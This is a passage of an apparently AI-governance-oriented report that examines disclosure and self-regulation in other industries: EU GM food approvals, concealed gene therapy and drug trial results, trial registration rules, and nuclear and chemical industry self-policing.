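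The other defense of the halt was consumer choice, which does not depend on GM food being dangerous. People may reasonably want to avoid a product on moral or environmental grounds, or because they dislike the company, and they cannot do so without a label. But supermarkets responded to labeling by removing the products, and by 2001, Vogel wrote, hardly any food carried the label because hardly any GM food was on sale. This took the choice away from people willing to buy it. Labeling also gave only a partial choice to people determined to avoid it, because most imported soy went into animal feed and the 2003 rules required no label on meat or milk from the animals that ate it.

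### What ended the halt and what it cost

New rules and trade pressure both helped to end the halt. The Commission had proposed the labeling and traceability rules in 2001, two years before the WTO complaint, so the complaint did not produce them. But it gave the Commission a strong reason to end the halt once the rules were in force. Public support for GM crops fell in almost every EU country between 1996 and 1999, then rose in most of them by 2002, according to Times Higher Education's *Lack of information and public scepticism on agricultural biotechnology*. GM food still had majority support in only four countries.

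The halt led to new rules that were supposed to restore trust, but the governments that had asked for them still would not rely on EU approvals. In June 2005 the Commission asked national governments to lift bans that Austria, France, Germany, Greece and Luxembourg had placed on eight approved products. They voted down all eight proposals, the first time that a qualified majority had rejected the Commission on a GM question, according to Times Higher Education's *GMOs* (2005).

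The American share of the EU's maize imports fell from 86% in 1995 to 12% in 1999, largely because the United States had approved eleven GM varieties and the EU only four. The decline cost about $200 million a year. American soybean exports also fell, from $2.6 billion to $1 billion, but American officials blamed most of the drop between 1997 and 1998 on cheaper beans from Argentina, many of which were also GM.

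European distrust also affected what companies sold elsewhere. In May 2004, days before the EU's first new approval, Monsanto dropped its plans to sell GM wheat in North America. Many American and Canadian farmers had feared they could not sell the wheat in Europe or Japan, according to RAND's *Perceptions of Food That Are an Ocean Apart* (2004). EU officials worried about losing the biotechnology industry altogether, and the Commission linked the 2002 survey to companies' departure from Europe. An opinion survey can't show why companies moved, but six years without approvals would give a seed company enough reason to leave.

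In surveys, 63% of Europeans were worried about GM ingredients in 2005, 66% in 2010 and 27% in 2019, according to *The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs*. The fall is probably smaller than it looks, because GM ingredients dropped only from sixth of 17 food worries in 2010 to eighth of 15 in 2019. This suggests that a change in how pollsters asked the question lowered the percentages for other worries too.

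By then the EU had given up trying to make its members agree on cultivation. In June 2014 ministers accepted a plan to let each government ban the growing of an approved crop for reasons other than health or the environment, such as its social and economic effects (Council of the EU's *Environment Council* (2014)). Under the system that followed, a government first asked the company to exclude the country's territory. If the company refused, the government could ban the crop by giving "compelling reasons". CMS Law-Now (2015) reported that commentators feared a legal patchwork. But governments no longer had to present their voters' dislike of GM crops as a finding about risk, which the WTO panel had caught them doing.

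## Concealed trial results in gene therapy and drugs

In the BSE scandal, officials reassured the public about a danger they did not understand. By contrast, in two American scandals in 1999 and 2004, university researchers testing a gene therapy and companies selling common drugs knew about bad trial results that patients and most doctors had never seen. Both scandals led to demands for disclosure, which proved much easier to enforce in some settings than in others.

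### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old, had a partial form of ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency, an inherited disorder in which the liver fails to clear ammonia from the blood. Diet and drugs mostly controlled it. On September 13, 1999, doctors at the University of Pennsylvania infused about 38 trillion virus particles into the artery that supplies his liver. The virus was an adenovirus, a type that can cause colds, which the researchers had disabled and loaded with a working copy of the faulty gene. The trial tested only safety, so Gelsinger could not expect to benefit, but he volunteered in the hope of helping babies with the severe form of the disease. His immune system reacted violently to the virus, and he died four days later. Steinbrook's *The Gelsinger Case* describes this as the first death that doctors attributed directly to gene transfer.

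Federal investigators then found that some earlier volunteers had suffered liver reactions so severe that the trial's protocol required a halt, but the researchers had not immediately told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drug trials. The researchers had also been slow to report that monkeys given a larger dose had developed liver failure and that some had died. They did not tell volunteers about the monkeys' deaths or the other patients' serious side effects. Gelsinger should not have taken part, because on the day of the infusion his liver was working below the level that the protocol required.

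The monkeys that died had received about 15 times Gelsinger's dose relative to body weight, and monkeys on his dose had only minor liver damage, so the deaths were a weaker warning than they seem. The researchers' handling of the volunteers' reactions is harder to excuse, because the trial would probably have been on hold before Gelsinger's infusion if they had followed their protocol. Penn maintained that nobody could have foreseen his death from the information available at the time.

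James Wilson, who directed Penn's Institute for Human Gene Therapy, also had a financial interest in the research, as did the university. Wilson had helped to found Genovo, a company that had rights to market his discoveries and gave the institute more than $4 million a year. He and his family owned 30% of the company, and the university owned 3.2%. The consent form mentioned these interests in one sentence, which was unusually candid for the time, but did not reveal their size. When another company agreed to buy Genovo in August 2000, Wilson was due shares then worth about $13.5 million, although their price later fell sharply. Wilson said that the prospect of financial gain had played no role in any clinical decision.

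In 1995, Penn's conflict of interest committee discussed how Wilson could make unbiased decisions about research in which he had a financial stake. According to Steinbrook, the draft minutes of one meeting included a question about how Wilson and the university could avoid liability if a patient died, but the final minutes did not. The committee let Wilson keep his shares but took away his vote in the company.

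Gelsinger's father, Paul, still trusted the doctors after his son's death and defended them for months while newspapers exposed their mistakes. He lost that trust at a public meeting in December 1999, when he learned that the treatment had never worked in any human being. The doctors had not told him this, and he had believed otherwise after talking to one of the lead researchers. In 2001 he wrote that research volunteers want above all a system they can trust, according to *Why too much biomedical research is often undeserving of the public's trust*.

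### Reports missing from public view

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose grants had given scientists a reason to keep to the 1974 pause, also oversaw gene therapy. Its guidelines required researchers to report every serious adverse event immediately. After Gelsinger's death, it asked everyone running a trial with an adenovirus for safety data and received reports of 691 serious adverse events. The NIH had never seen 652 of them, according to California Healthline's *GENE THERAPY*, so researchers had reported only 39, or under 6%, on time. The Cancer Letter (2000) reported that the events came from 93 trials and that Senator Bill Frist, who chaired a hearing on the subject, called the failure "inexcusable". In March 2000 the NIH raised the count to 970 and disclosed about 100 more events from other gene therapy trials, according to California Healthline's *HUMAN TRIALS*.

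These numbers do not mean that gene therapy had injured hundreds of people, because a serious adverse event is any death, life-threatening illness, hospital stay or similar harm during a trial, whatever the cause. Many of the volunteers were already gravely ill. Patterson (2000), who ran the NIH office that received the reports, testified to the Senate that most of the events came from the volunteers' underlying diseases, other drugs such as chemotherapy, or known effects of the viruses, such as fever. But some of the cases reported late were alarming. At one medical center, researchers had suspended a trial in June 1999 after three of the first six participants died, and the NIH learned of it only after Gelsinger's death.

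Raub (2000), a health department official, told the Senate that the FDA had received the reports on time. But the FDA could not normally publish them, because the law treated them as the confidential property of the companies and universities running the trials. The NIH did publish what it received, and some sponsors labeled their reports proprietary to prevent publication. So the agency that could stop a trial had the information, but patients and researchers running similar trials mostly did not. Evaluators of AI models could likewise be unable to publish test results if developers could classify them as trade secrets.

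Many researchers ignored the NIH's reporting rule. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist at Georgetown University, told senators that they did not take it seriously, according to California Healthline. The NIH could suspend or withdraw an institution's grants for breaking the rule, but it could not easily tell that a report was missing when only the researchers and the FDA knew about the event. In 1997 the NIH had also taken away its advisory committee's power to approve new types of gene therapy trial. A working group convened by the NIH heard that many people took this to mean that the committee's advice was unimportant (NIH, *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects in Gene Transfer Research*, 2000). Responding to a similar suggestion, Patterson said that the duty to report had never depended on who approved the trials.

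### What changed in gene therapy

On January 21, 2000, the FDA ordered Penn to close all seven of the institute's gene therapy trials. Penn first hoped to reopen the program, but in May it decided that the institute would do no more research on people. The institute closed in 2002.

Regulators tightened the rules for everyone else. In December 1999 the FDA began sending the NIH weekly notices of the adverse events reported to it, so that the NIH could learn of events that researchers had not reported to the NIH themselves. From March 2000 sponsors had to submit their plans for monitoring patients to the FDA in advance. The NIH's working group recommended that no volunteer enter a trial until the advisory committee had finished reviewing it, and that nobody treat serious adverse events as trade secrets. In 2004 the two agencies opened a public database of gene therapy trials.

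Officials said openly that the rules were meant to protect public trust. According to Raub, President Clinton asked for a plan because he feared that public uncertainty about safety would discourage people from joining trials. Lana Skirboll, an NIH official, said that researchers could not achieve the benefits of gene therapy "if we don't have the patient's trust." Distrust affected the rules directly because researchers needed volunteers to start a trial, even if they could work without the good opinion of most Americans.

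The reforms had limits. At the NIH committee's meeting in March 2000, its chair introduced a proposal from a member of the public for a moratorium on some trials that used viruses. The committee rejected it after a hearing, according to Werner (2000). Members also disagreed about how much researchers should have to report. Seachrist quotes M. Louise Markert of Duke University, who thought that immediate reports of expected side effects in very sick people would be "a great burden to the investigator." By July the committee had stopped seeking immediate reports of all serious events and wanted only those related to the therapy (BioCentury's *RAC retreats a bit on adverse events* (2000)). That spared the NIH many reports of cancer patients who had died of their disease, but someone still had to judge whether the therapy was to blame, and whoever did so could be tempted to conceal harm.

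The penalties were small. In 2005 Penn paid the government $517,496, and the Children's National Medical Center in Washington, whose researcher Mark Batshaw had helped lead the trial, paid $514,622. Neither institution admitted wrongdoing. Wilson accepted restrictions on his research with human subjects until 2010. The case had a more lasting effect on Penn's office for overseeing research, which grew from 5 full-time staff to 23. The NIH kept its separate reporting system until 2019, then left the FDA and local review boards to oversee individual trials.

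Gene therapy slowed after 1999 but did not collapse. The FDA received 55 applications to begin testing new gene therapies in fiscal year 1999, out of about 280 since 1989. In the *Journal of Gene Medicine*'s worldwide database, the number of new trials dipped after 1999, reached a low in 2003 and had roughly recovered by 2006. Live Science's *A tragic gene therapy death that stalled the field for a decade* (2025) blames the skepticism that followed Gelsinger's death, but there was a second cause. According to *DNA as Therapeutics; an Update*, in January 2003 the FDA halted trials that used another type of virus in blood stem cells, after two children in a French trial developed a leukemia-like condition. It eased the halt in April. The 2003 low therefore reflects a newly discovered danger as well as distrust. Biotechnology shares crashed from the spring of 2000, which makes it hard to say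 how much funding the scandal cost.

### Paroxetine and Vioxx

In June 2004 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued the drug company GlaxoSmithKline over paroxetine, an antidepressant sold as Paxil. Many doctors were prescribing it to children and teenagers, which was legal even though regulators had not approved that use. The company had run at least five trials in young people and published only one. Spitzer alleged that the unpublished trials had failed to show that the drug treated depression in young people and suggested that it might increase suicidal thoughts and behavior. His lawyers had an internal company document from 1998 about managing the release of the data to limit commercial harm. The company denied wrongdoing and settled in August for $2.5 million, a small sum for a firm of its size, but it agreed to post summaries of its trials online.

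On September 30 of the same year, the American company Merck withdrew Vioxx, a painkiller that millions of people took for arthritis. A Merck trial testing whether the drug prevented colon growths had found that it about doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes after 18 months of use. In an earlier trial, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2000, patients on Vioxx had also had more heart attacks than those on an older painkiller, and Merck had argued that the older drug protected the heart. The journal's editors later published an expression of concern because the article had left out three heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx.

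The paroxetine case is a clear example of a company not publishing trials. The Vioxx case is more complicated, since Merck had published the worrying trial, the FDA had the full figures, and Merck withdrew the drug because of its own research. A rule requiring companies to disclose which trials they were running would have helped doctors much more with paroxetine than with Vioxx.

### The journal editors' rule

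Researchers had argued for more than 30 years that sponsors should register their trials publicly before the results were known, so that others would notice if a trial went unreported. A 1997 US law required sponsors to register trials of drugs for serious diseases, but it carried no penalty. The government's registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, but many companies registered few of their trials.

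In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members included the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Lancet* and *JAMA*, announced that their journals would refuse to publish unregistered trials. From July 2005, sponsors had to register new trials before enrolling the first patient, and they had until September 2005 to register trials already under way. *The ICMJE and URM* explains that the registry had to be free to search and run by a non-profit body, and that only ClinicalTrials.gov qualified at the time. The editors wrote that people volunteer for research because they trust that it will help others, and that concealed results betray that trust. The paroxetine suit had been in the news all summer when they announced the rule. Merck withdrew Vioxx about three weeks later, too late to have prompted the rule, but the withdrawal probably made it harder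 to resist.

Bhatt (2008), in *Registration of clinical trials*, reports that companies at first feared registration would be burdensome and help competitors, but that their response was then "overwhelming". Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), who worked on the registry, counted 13,153 registered trials in May 2005 and 22,714 in October, a rise of 73%.

The editors enforced registration without inspectors or fines, by refusing to publish unregistered trials. They could rely on refusal because drug companies use articles in leading journals to persuade doctors to prescribe their products, and academic researchers need the articles for their careers. An editor can check for a registration number in a minute, at the moment when the researchers want something from the journal. The NIH could take away grants, but it had to discover events that nobody had told it about.

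The editors also faced a coordination problem. A journal that accepted an unregistered trial while its rivals refused would have gained a major article and perhaps sold many reprints to the drug's manufacturer. By announcing the rule together, the editors removed most of that temptation, because a company could not easily take its trial to another equally respected journal.

The requirement to register before the first patient enrolled also mattered, because companies had to decide before they knew which trials they would like to hide. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a company's trials succeed, publishing a success in a leading journal is worth 100, hiding a failure is worth 60, and registering a trial costs 1. A company that registers every trial in advance can expect 50 − 1 = 49 per trial, assuming that it can't then hide any failures. A company that registers none can expect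 30, all of it from hiding failures, so it does better by registering. But if it could wait for the results, it would register only the successes, hide the failures and expect almost 80.

### Where the editors' power ended

The editors could refuse an article but couldn't make anyone submit one, so a company could register a trial, see it fail and publish nothing. Outsiders would at least know that the trial existed and could ask what had happened to it.

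Editors also didn't always apply their own rule. *Is Mandatory Prospective Trial Registration Working to Prevent Publication of Unregistered Trials* examined 181 trials published in five leading psychiatry journals between 2009 and 2013, all of which should have been registered in advance. Sponsors had not registered 21 of them and had registered 61 late. Only 60 were registered on time with a clearly defined main outcome, the measurement the researchers had said they would use to judge the treatment. In 17 of those 60, the article showed signs that the researchers had changed the outcome or reported it selectively. Checking registration takes a minute, but an editor still has to do it, and somebody has to compare the article with the registry entry.

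Congress addressed the missing results in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 (FDAAA). Sponsors of covered trials must register them within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and normally post summary results on ClinicalTrials.gov within 12 months of collecting the main data. The law allows fines of up to $10,000 a day, but the detailed regulations took effect only in January 2017. Jesse Gelsinger died in a Phase I trial, the earliest type of safety trial, and *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* points out that the law does not cover Phase I trials.

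The law seems to have worked well for trials of drugs that companies were trying to get approved. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* compared trials the law covered with trials it did not cover, all of drugs for psychiatric and neurological conditions.

| Trials supporting approval of these drugs | Before FDAAA | After FDAAA |
|---|---|---|
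| Registered | 65 of 101 | 41 of 41 |
| Results posted on the registry | 10 of 101 | 41 of 41 |
| Unfavorable trials left unpublished | 10 of 29 | 0 of 6 |
| Unfavorable trials published with a misleading interpretation | 7 of 29 | 1 of 6 |

The last two rows rest on only six later trials, so they are weak evidence. The rise in posted results is much clearer, but all of these trials supported an approved drug. Companies posted most of the later results within 30 days of approval, when they had strong reason to stay on good terms with the FDA.

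Compliance was much worse among trials in general. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) followed 4,209 trials that were due to report under the 2017 regulations. Sponsors posted results within the one-year deadline for 1,722 trials (41%), and 2,686 (64%) had results at all. Drug and device companies had about three times the odds of reporting on time that universities, hospitals and other non-commercial sponsors had. The rate of on-time reporting had not improved since the middle of 2018. The government had not yet fined anybody, so the expected fine for reporting late was close to zero. The FDA did not send its first formal notice of noncompliance until April 2021.

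Sponsors that the American law doesn't bind did even worse. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that in October 2020, thirty leading British universities had not posted results on the American registry for 1,468 trials, about 90% of those checked. The law applied to only four of these trials. The universities may have published some of the missing results in journals, but not necessarily with the registry's standard set of outcomes and side effects.

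A posted result can also differ from the published one. In *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020) found at least one discrepancy between the registry and the article in 74% of the large late-stage trials they examined, which leading journals published in 2016 and the first half of 2017. Some discrepancies may be innocent, such as a different count of participants. The registry makes them visible, but nobody has the job of resolving them.

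Researchers have kept registering their studies. By July 2024 ClinicalTrials.gov held information on more than 500,000 studies, most of which FDAAA does not require anyone to register. Journals are only part of the reason, because funders and ethics committees now require registration too. Researchers comply best when someone whose approval they need asks for the disclosure at a fixed point, before publishing an article or approving a drug. Once a trial has ended and nobody needs to approve anything, researchers often report the results late or not at all.

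### Did people come to trust drug companies again?

More disclosure did not make drug companies popular. Each August Gallup asks Americans whether they view 25 industries positively or negatively. Gallup (2015) reported that opinion of the drug industry had become narrowly positive in 2014 and then turned negative again. By 2019 the industry ranked last, according to Center for Biosimilars' *public opinion of pharma industry hits lowest point ever in gallup poll*.

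| Year | Positive view of the drug industry (%) | Negative view (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 40 | 36 |
| 2015 | 35 | 43 |
| 2019 | 27 | 58 |
| 2025 | 28 | about 60 |

In 2023 the pharmaceutical industry's positive rating fell to its lowest point since the series began in 2001. Gallup's *Retail, Pharmaceutical Industries Slip in Public Esteem* attributes the fall to Republicans, who viewed drug companies more favorably than Democrats did in 2015. The rating rose eight points from 2024 to 2025, according to Gallup's *Farming, Computer, Restaurant Industries Lead U.S. Ratings*, which also found that people tend to rate industries more highly when their own party holds the presidency.

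These ratings can't show whether registration made drug companies more trustworthy. Americans also blame the industry for high prices and for its part in the opioid epidemic, and few of them have ever looked up a trial. The registry's main users are journal editors, regulators and researchers who combine the results of many trials, and they can use it to catch a company that drops a failed trial. The risk of being caught gives companies a reason to behave better, but the registry doesn't give most patients what O'Neill wanted, which was evidence that non-experts can judge for themselves.

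## Industry self-policing after Three Mile Island and Bhopal

Medical journals could make drug companies register their trials because the companies wanted to publish in them. Companies that try to police one another usually have less power, since a firm can do business without its rivals' approval. Two American industries tried self-policing after disasters, with different results. Electric utilities began inspecting one another's nuclear plants after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Chemical manufacturers adopted a common code of conduct after a gas leak at a factory in Bhopal, India, in 1984.

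### Why the utilities acted together

On March 28, 1979, part of the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island melted, although the plant contained the meltdown. President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission led by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. The Kemeny Commission called for strict federal standards, but it also said that the industry must "set and police its own standards of excellence". In December 1979, two months after the commission reported, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

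The utilities had little history of cooperation. Joseph Rees's detailed study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), found that officials remembered each company before Three Mile Island as an "island unto itself". The accident convinced them that one badly run plant could ruin them all. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) quotes INPO's founding chairman: "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." It also cites an earlier study which found that electric utility shares in general lost value after the accident, and notes that regulators had approved no new American plant since.

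The public distrusted the nuclear industry, and the better-run utilities had reason to distrust the worse-run ones. The national commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. It thought the utilities policed themselves mainly because they feared that voters and the government would not let them operate if accidents continued.

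### Inspections, grades and insurance

When the oil spill commission reported in 2011, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites. INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. Each inspection took five or six weeks, including two at the plant. The team looked at operations, maintenance, engineering and training, and watched how operators performed in a simulator. INPO avoided checklists because it did not want plants to treat safety as box-ticking. It could hire inspectors as expert as the people they inspected because it matched the industry's salaries, which a government agency can seldom do.

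INPO now also monitors plants between inspections. It collects data on each plant's equipment, power output and number of events, and companies can compare their plants with the rest of the industry, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

INPO graded each site it inspected from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade. About 40% of sites had a 1, 40% to 50% had a 2, and 10% to 15% had a 3 or a 4. The chief executive responsible for a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot. A 5 triggered a shutdown, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. At the dinner for everyone at the conference, INPO congratulated only the sites with a 1. Executives sometimes offered to lend staff to a struggling company.

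The grades also affected the cost of insurance. The utilities insured their plants through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covered property damage, decontamination and interruptions to power. Its staff could read INPO's grades at INPO's office but not take copies, and it charged lower premiums for sites with good grades. A utility that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight elsewhere, and none ever tried to do so.

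The last part of the system was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can close a plant. INPO met NRC officials four times a year and told them if it found serious problems at a plant. The best-known example is Peach Bottom, Philadelphia Electric's plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported widespread safety problems there, including employees asleep on the job. INPO sent letters and scheduled more inspections but was not satisfied with the company's response. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut down. When Philadelphia Electric submitted a restart plan, a panel of industry experts convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

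The oil spill commission treats Peach Bottom as the moment when utilities learned how much power INPO had. But INPO's pressure alone had not fixed the plant, and the company's leadership changed only after the NRC closed it.

### Did the inspections make nuclear plants safer?

Nuclear plants became safer while INPO was inspecting them. According to the oil spill commission, over three decades the industry greatly reduced automatic emergency shutdowns and cut its "collective radiation accident rates" to a sixth of their 1980s level. Emergency shutdowns are a useful indicator because, unlike meltdowns, they happen often enough to reveal a trend. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that MIT researchers modeled INPO's effects in 1998 and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power.

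It's harder to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. All the utilities joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and the NRC was inspecting the same plants. The utilities also had a financial reason to avoid emergency shutdowns. INPO's Jeff Place told Camacho that recovering from even a simple one costs about $10 million. Rees concluded that INPO had been highly successful. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has sometimes accused both INPO and the NRC of not inspecting plants rigorously enough, and has questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry funds it.

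### The chemical industry's code

On December 3, 1984, methyl isocyanate, a poisonous gas, leaked from a Union Carbide factory in Bhopal and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Union Carbide's plant in Institute, West Virginia, also had a leak soon afterwards. Some insurers became reluctant to cover any chemical company, however safe it was.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, while the unfavorable share rose from 40% to 58%. People mostly did not distinguish one company from another unless they lived within a few miles of a plant, an exception that Tirole's model of shared reputation would predict.

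The Canadian chemical industry started Responsible Care in 1985. The American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted the program in 1988 (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado 2013, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*), and its members ratified it in October 1989. The association, which later became the American Chemistry Council, required every member company to take part. It wanted to improve its members' safety and environmental record and thereby the public's opinion of them. It also expected stricter regulation, and the researcher Givel, who studied its confidential documents, concluded that Responsible Care was a publicity effort to prevent that. Nash, in a National Academies volume, observed that trade associations had imposed environmental codes only in industries that people considered untrustworthy, unsafe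 or lacking in self-control.

Responsible Care had ten guiding principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes covered pollution, accidents, workers' health, transport, products and relations with neighbors. They required certain kinds of activity but set no targets for results. For example, King and Lenox point out that a company could satisfy the pollution code's requirement for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" by using less paper in its offices.

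Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider checked the reports. One of the association's board members called its approach to enforcement a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". It could expel a member that persistently ignored the code, but it never had, and it offered help to companies that fell behind instead.

### Did members cut pollution faster?

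King and Lenox tested whether this gentle pressure worked. Since 1987 the law had required American factories to report their toxic chemical releases to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The study used the reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 chemical plants, which belonged to about 1,500 companies. Of those companies, 130 were members of Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Members tended to be large, so they owned about a third of the plants.

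Some chemicals are far more dangerous than others, so the researchers weighted each release by toxicity. They used the EPA's thresholds for reporting accidental spills, which range from 1 pound for the most toxic chemicals, such as arsenic, to 5,000 pounds for fairly harmless ones, such as isopropyl alcohol. So a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. For each branch of the industry and each year, they estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally release, then scored each plant by how far it was above or below that amount.

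Companies that were dirtier than others in their branch of the chemical industry were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members. That difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with its own earlier record, but they found no sign that membership had helped. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half over the decade. Progress sped up after 1990, but only among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that membership may have served as a "smoke screen", because a company that did little could point to the same code as one that did a lot.

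Members' poor results may also have innocent explanations. Members may have reported their releases more carefully, which would make them look dirtier, or they may already have made the cheapest improvements. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) addresses the possibility that companies expecting trouble cutting pollution are more likely to join, in which case the program would not be to blame for their poor results.

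To estimate the effect of Responsible Care itself, the researchers used the fact that a company joined on behalf of all its plants. Suppose political pressure in New Jersey forces Dow to clean up a plant there. Joining the program then costs Dow less, so its Louisiana plant is more likely to become a member's plant, for reasons unrelated to conditions in Louisiana. The researchers compared plants whose membership varied for outside reasons like this.

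A study of 3,278 plants belonging to 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001 found that membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants of non-members. The average plant was cutting pollution by 4% a year, so the increase equals about four years of lost progress. The method assumes that pressure on one plant does not affect pollution at the same company's other plants, which may not hold exactly. Still, two studies with different methods found no benefit to the environment.

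The results were much better for accidents than for pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. A second method, which matched members' plants with similar non-member plants, gave a reduction less than a quarter as large. Even the smaller estimate implied savings of $180 million a year. The results for accidents and pollution may differ because an explosion damages the company's own plant and makes the news, while routine releases do neither.

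### Why investors stopped worrying

Barnett and King measured how much one chemical company's accident hurt the others. They studied 92 accidents at American chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000 in which someone was hurt or killed, leaving out Bhopal because it was so extreme. For each accident, they calculated how far the share prices of 735 companies with chemical operations moved over the next five days from what the general market would predict.

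| Period | Average loss in the share price of other companies in the same branch after an accident |
|---|---|
| 1980–1984, before Bhopal | About 0.3% |
| 1985–1989, between Bhopal and Responsible Care | About 1.1% |
| 1990–2000, after Responsible Care began | Negligible |

The company that had the accident lost about 1.4% of its value. In a branch of the industry made up of ten equally valuable companies, an accident at one of them in the late 1980s would also have cost the other nine an average of 1.1% each. The company that had the accident would have borne only about an eighth of the total loss, so it would have spent too little on safety from the other companies' point of view.

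After 1989 an accident at a member company did less damage to the rest of the industry, but when another company had an accident, members' shares were no better protected than those of non-members. Members were therefore paying for something that benefited the whole industry. Barnett and King suspect that the benefit came from communication. Companies gave thousands of plant tours, spent millions of dollars on advertising and helped one another respond to emergencies. One city manager who toured an Exxon plant said, "I don't harbor the fears that I had." Barnett and King did not measure communication directly, but they checked whether the damage had shrunk because memories of Bhopal had faded and found no clear sign of it.

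On pollution, trust seems to have recovered without the industry becoming more trustworthy. But Barnett and King wrote before the accident study. If members really were having fewer accidents, investors had some reason to be calmer about them, although the public could still have been misled about pollution.

### Outside certification

The association gradually brought in outsiders to review its members. In 1996 it added a voluntary peer review, which checked whether a company had suitable management systems but did not audit its emissions. In 2002 it announced compulsory certification by independent auditors, which it launched in 2005. Every member had to complete its audits by the end of 2007 and renew its certification every three years.

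Academic criticism seems to have contributed to the change. According to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cited a federal report that credited his research with Lenox with a direct role in the reform. When the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) covered that research, an industry spokesman replied that the association had already replaced the old codes. The program was also losing its purpose. Laws covered 75% of its original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988, so if the companies had hoped the code would hold off regulation, it did not do so for long.

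Certification had little measurable effect. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant average effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. Auditors certified that a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, which it could have without polluting less. INPO's inspectors, by contrast, spent two weeks watching how people ran the plant.

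### Why the results differed

| | Nuclear utilities | Chemical manufacturers before 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | All 26 utilities with nuclear plants | About 160 of some 1,500 companies |
| Who checked them | INPO staff and employees of other utilities | Each company checked itself |
| Consequences of doing badly | Questions from other chief executives, higher insurance premiums and possible referral to the NRC | Offers of help |
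| Cost of leaving | Possible loss of insurance | Loss of association membership |

The number of companies mattered because 26 chief executives could meet in one room and remember who had performed badly the year before. The chemical association also held meetings where leading companies could press the laggards, and the oil spill commission rated this informal pressure more highly than King and Lenox did. But a chemical company that disliked the pressure could leave the association, and most of its competitors had never joined.

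Utilities also had less reason to undercut one another because government regulation limited competition between them. Chemical companies competed directly, and American antitrust law often prevents competitors from punishing one another for breaking a joint agreement. King and Lenox give this as one reason the association was weak.

The regulator probably mattered most. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice chose to give the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. A utility that ignored INPO therefore risked losing its income. The EPA could enforce environmental law against chemical companies, but Responsible Care had no similar way to refer its worst members to a regulator.

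Electric utilities' handling of coal ash, the toxic waste from coal-fired power plants, supports this explanation. When political opposition blocked federal and state rules on coal ash, the EPA stepped back and the utilities followed their own voluntary plan. In 2008 a dam in eastern Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The same industry that policed its nuclear plants did much worse where it had no strong regulator behind it, although a coal ash spill also frightened the public less than a meltdown would have.

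Oil companies have found it hard to copy INPO. The oil spill commission recommended a similar institute for offshore drilling, but noted that the industry had many kinds of companies and that its technology kept changing. Executives would want assurance that working together on safety would not break antitrust law, and a senior regulator warned that inspections might reveal secrets to competitors. Nuclear utilities had few such secrets because they ran a small number of well-known reactor designs.

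### Monitoring the public could not see

INPO kept its grades from the public. When it shared a lesson from one plant with the others, it removed the plant's name. This secrecy probably made the system work better, because managers are more likely to admit mistakes to an inspector who won't publish them. It also spared the industry the loss of trust that Slovic's work predicts when bad news comes out.

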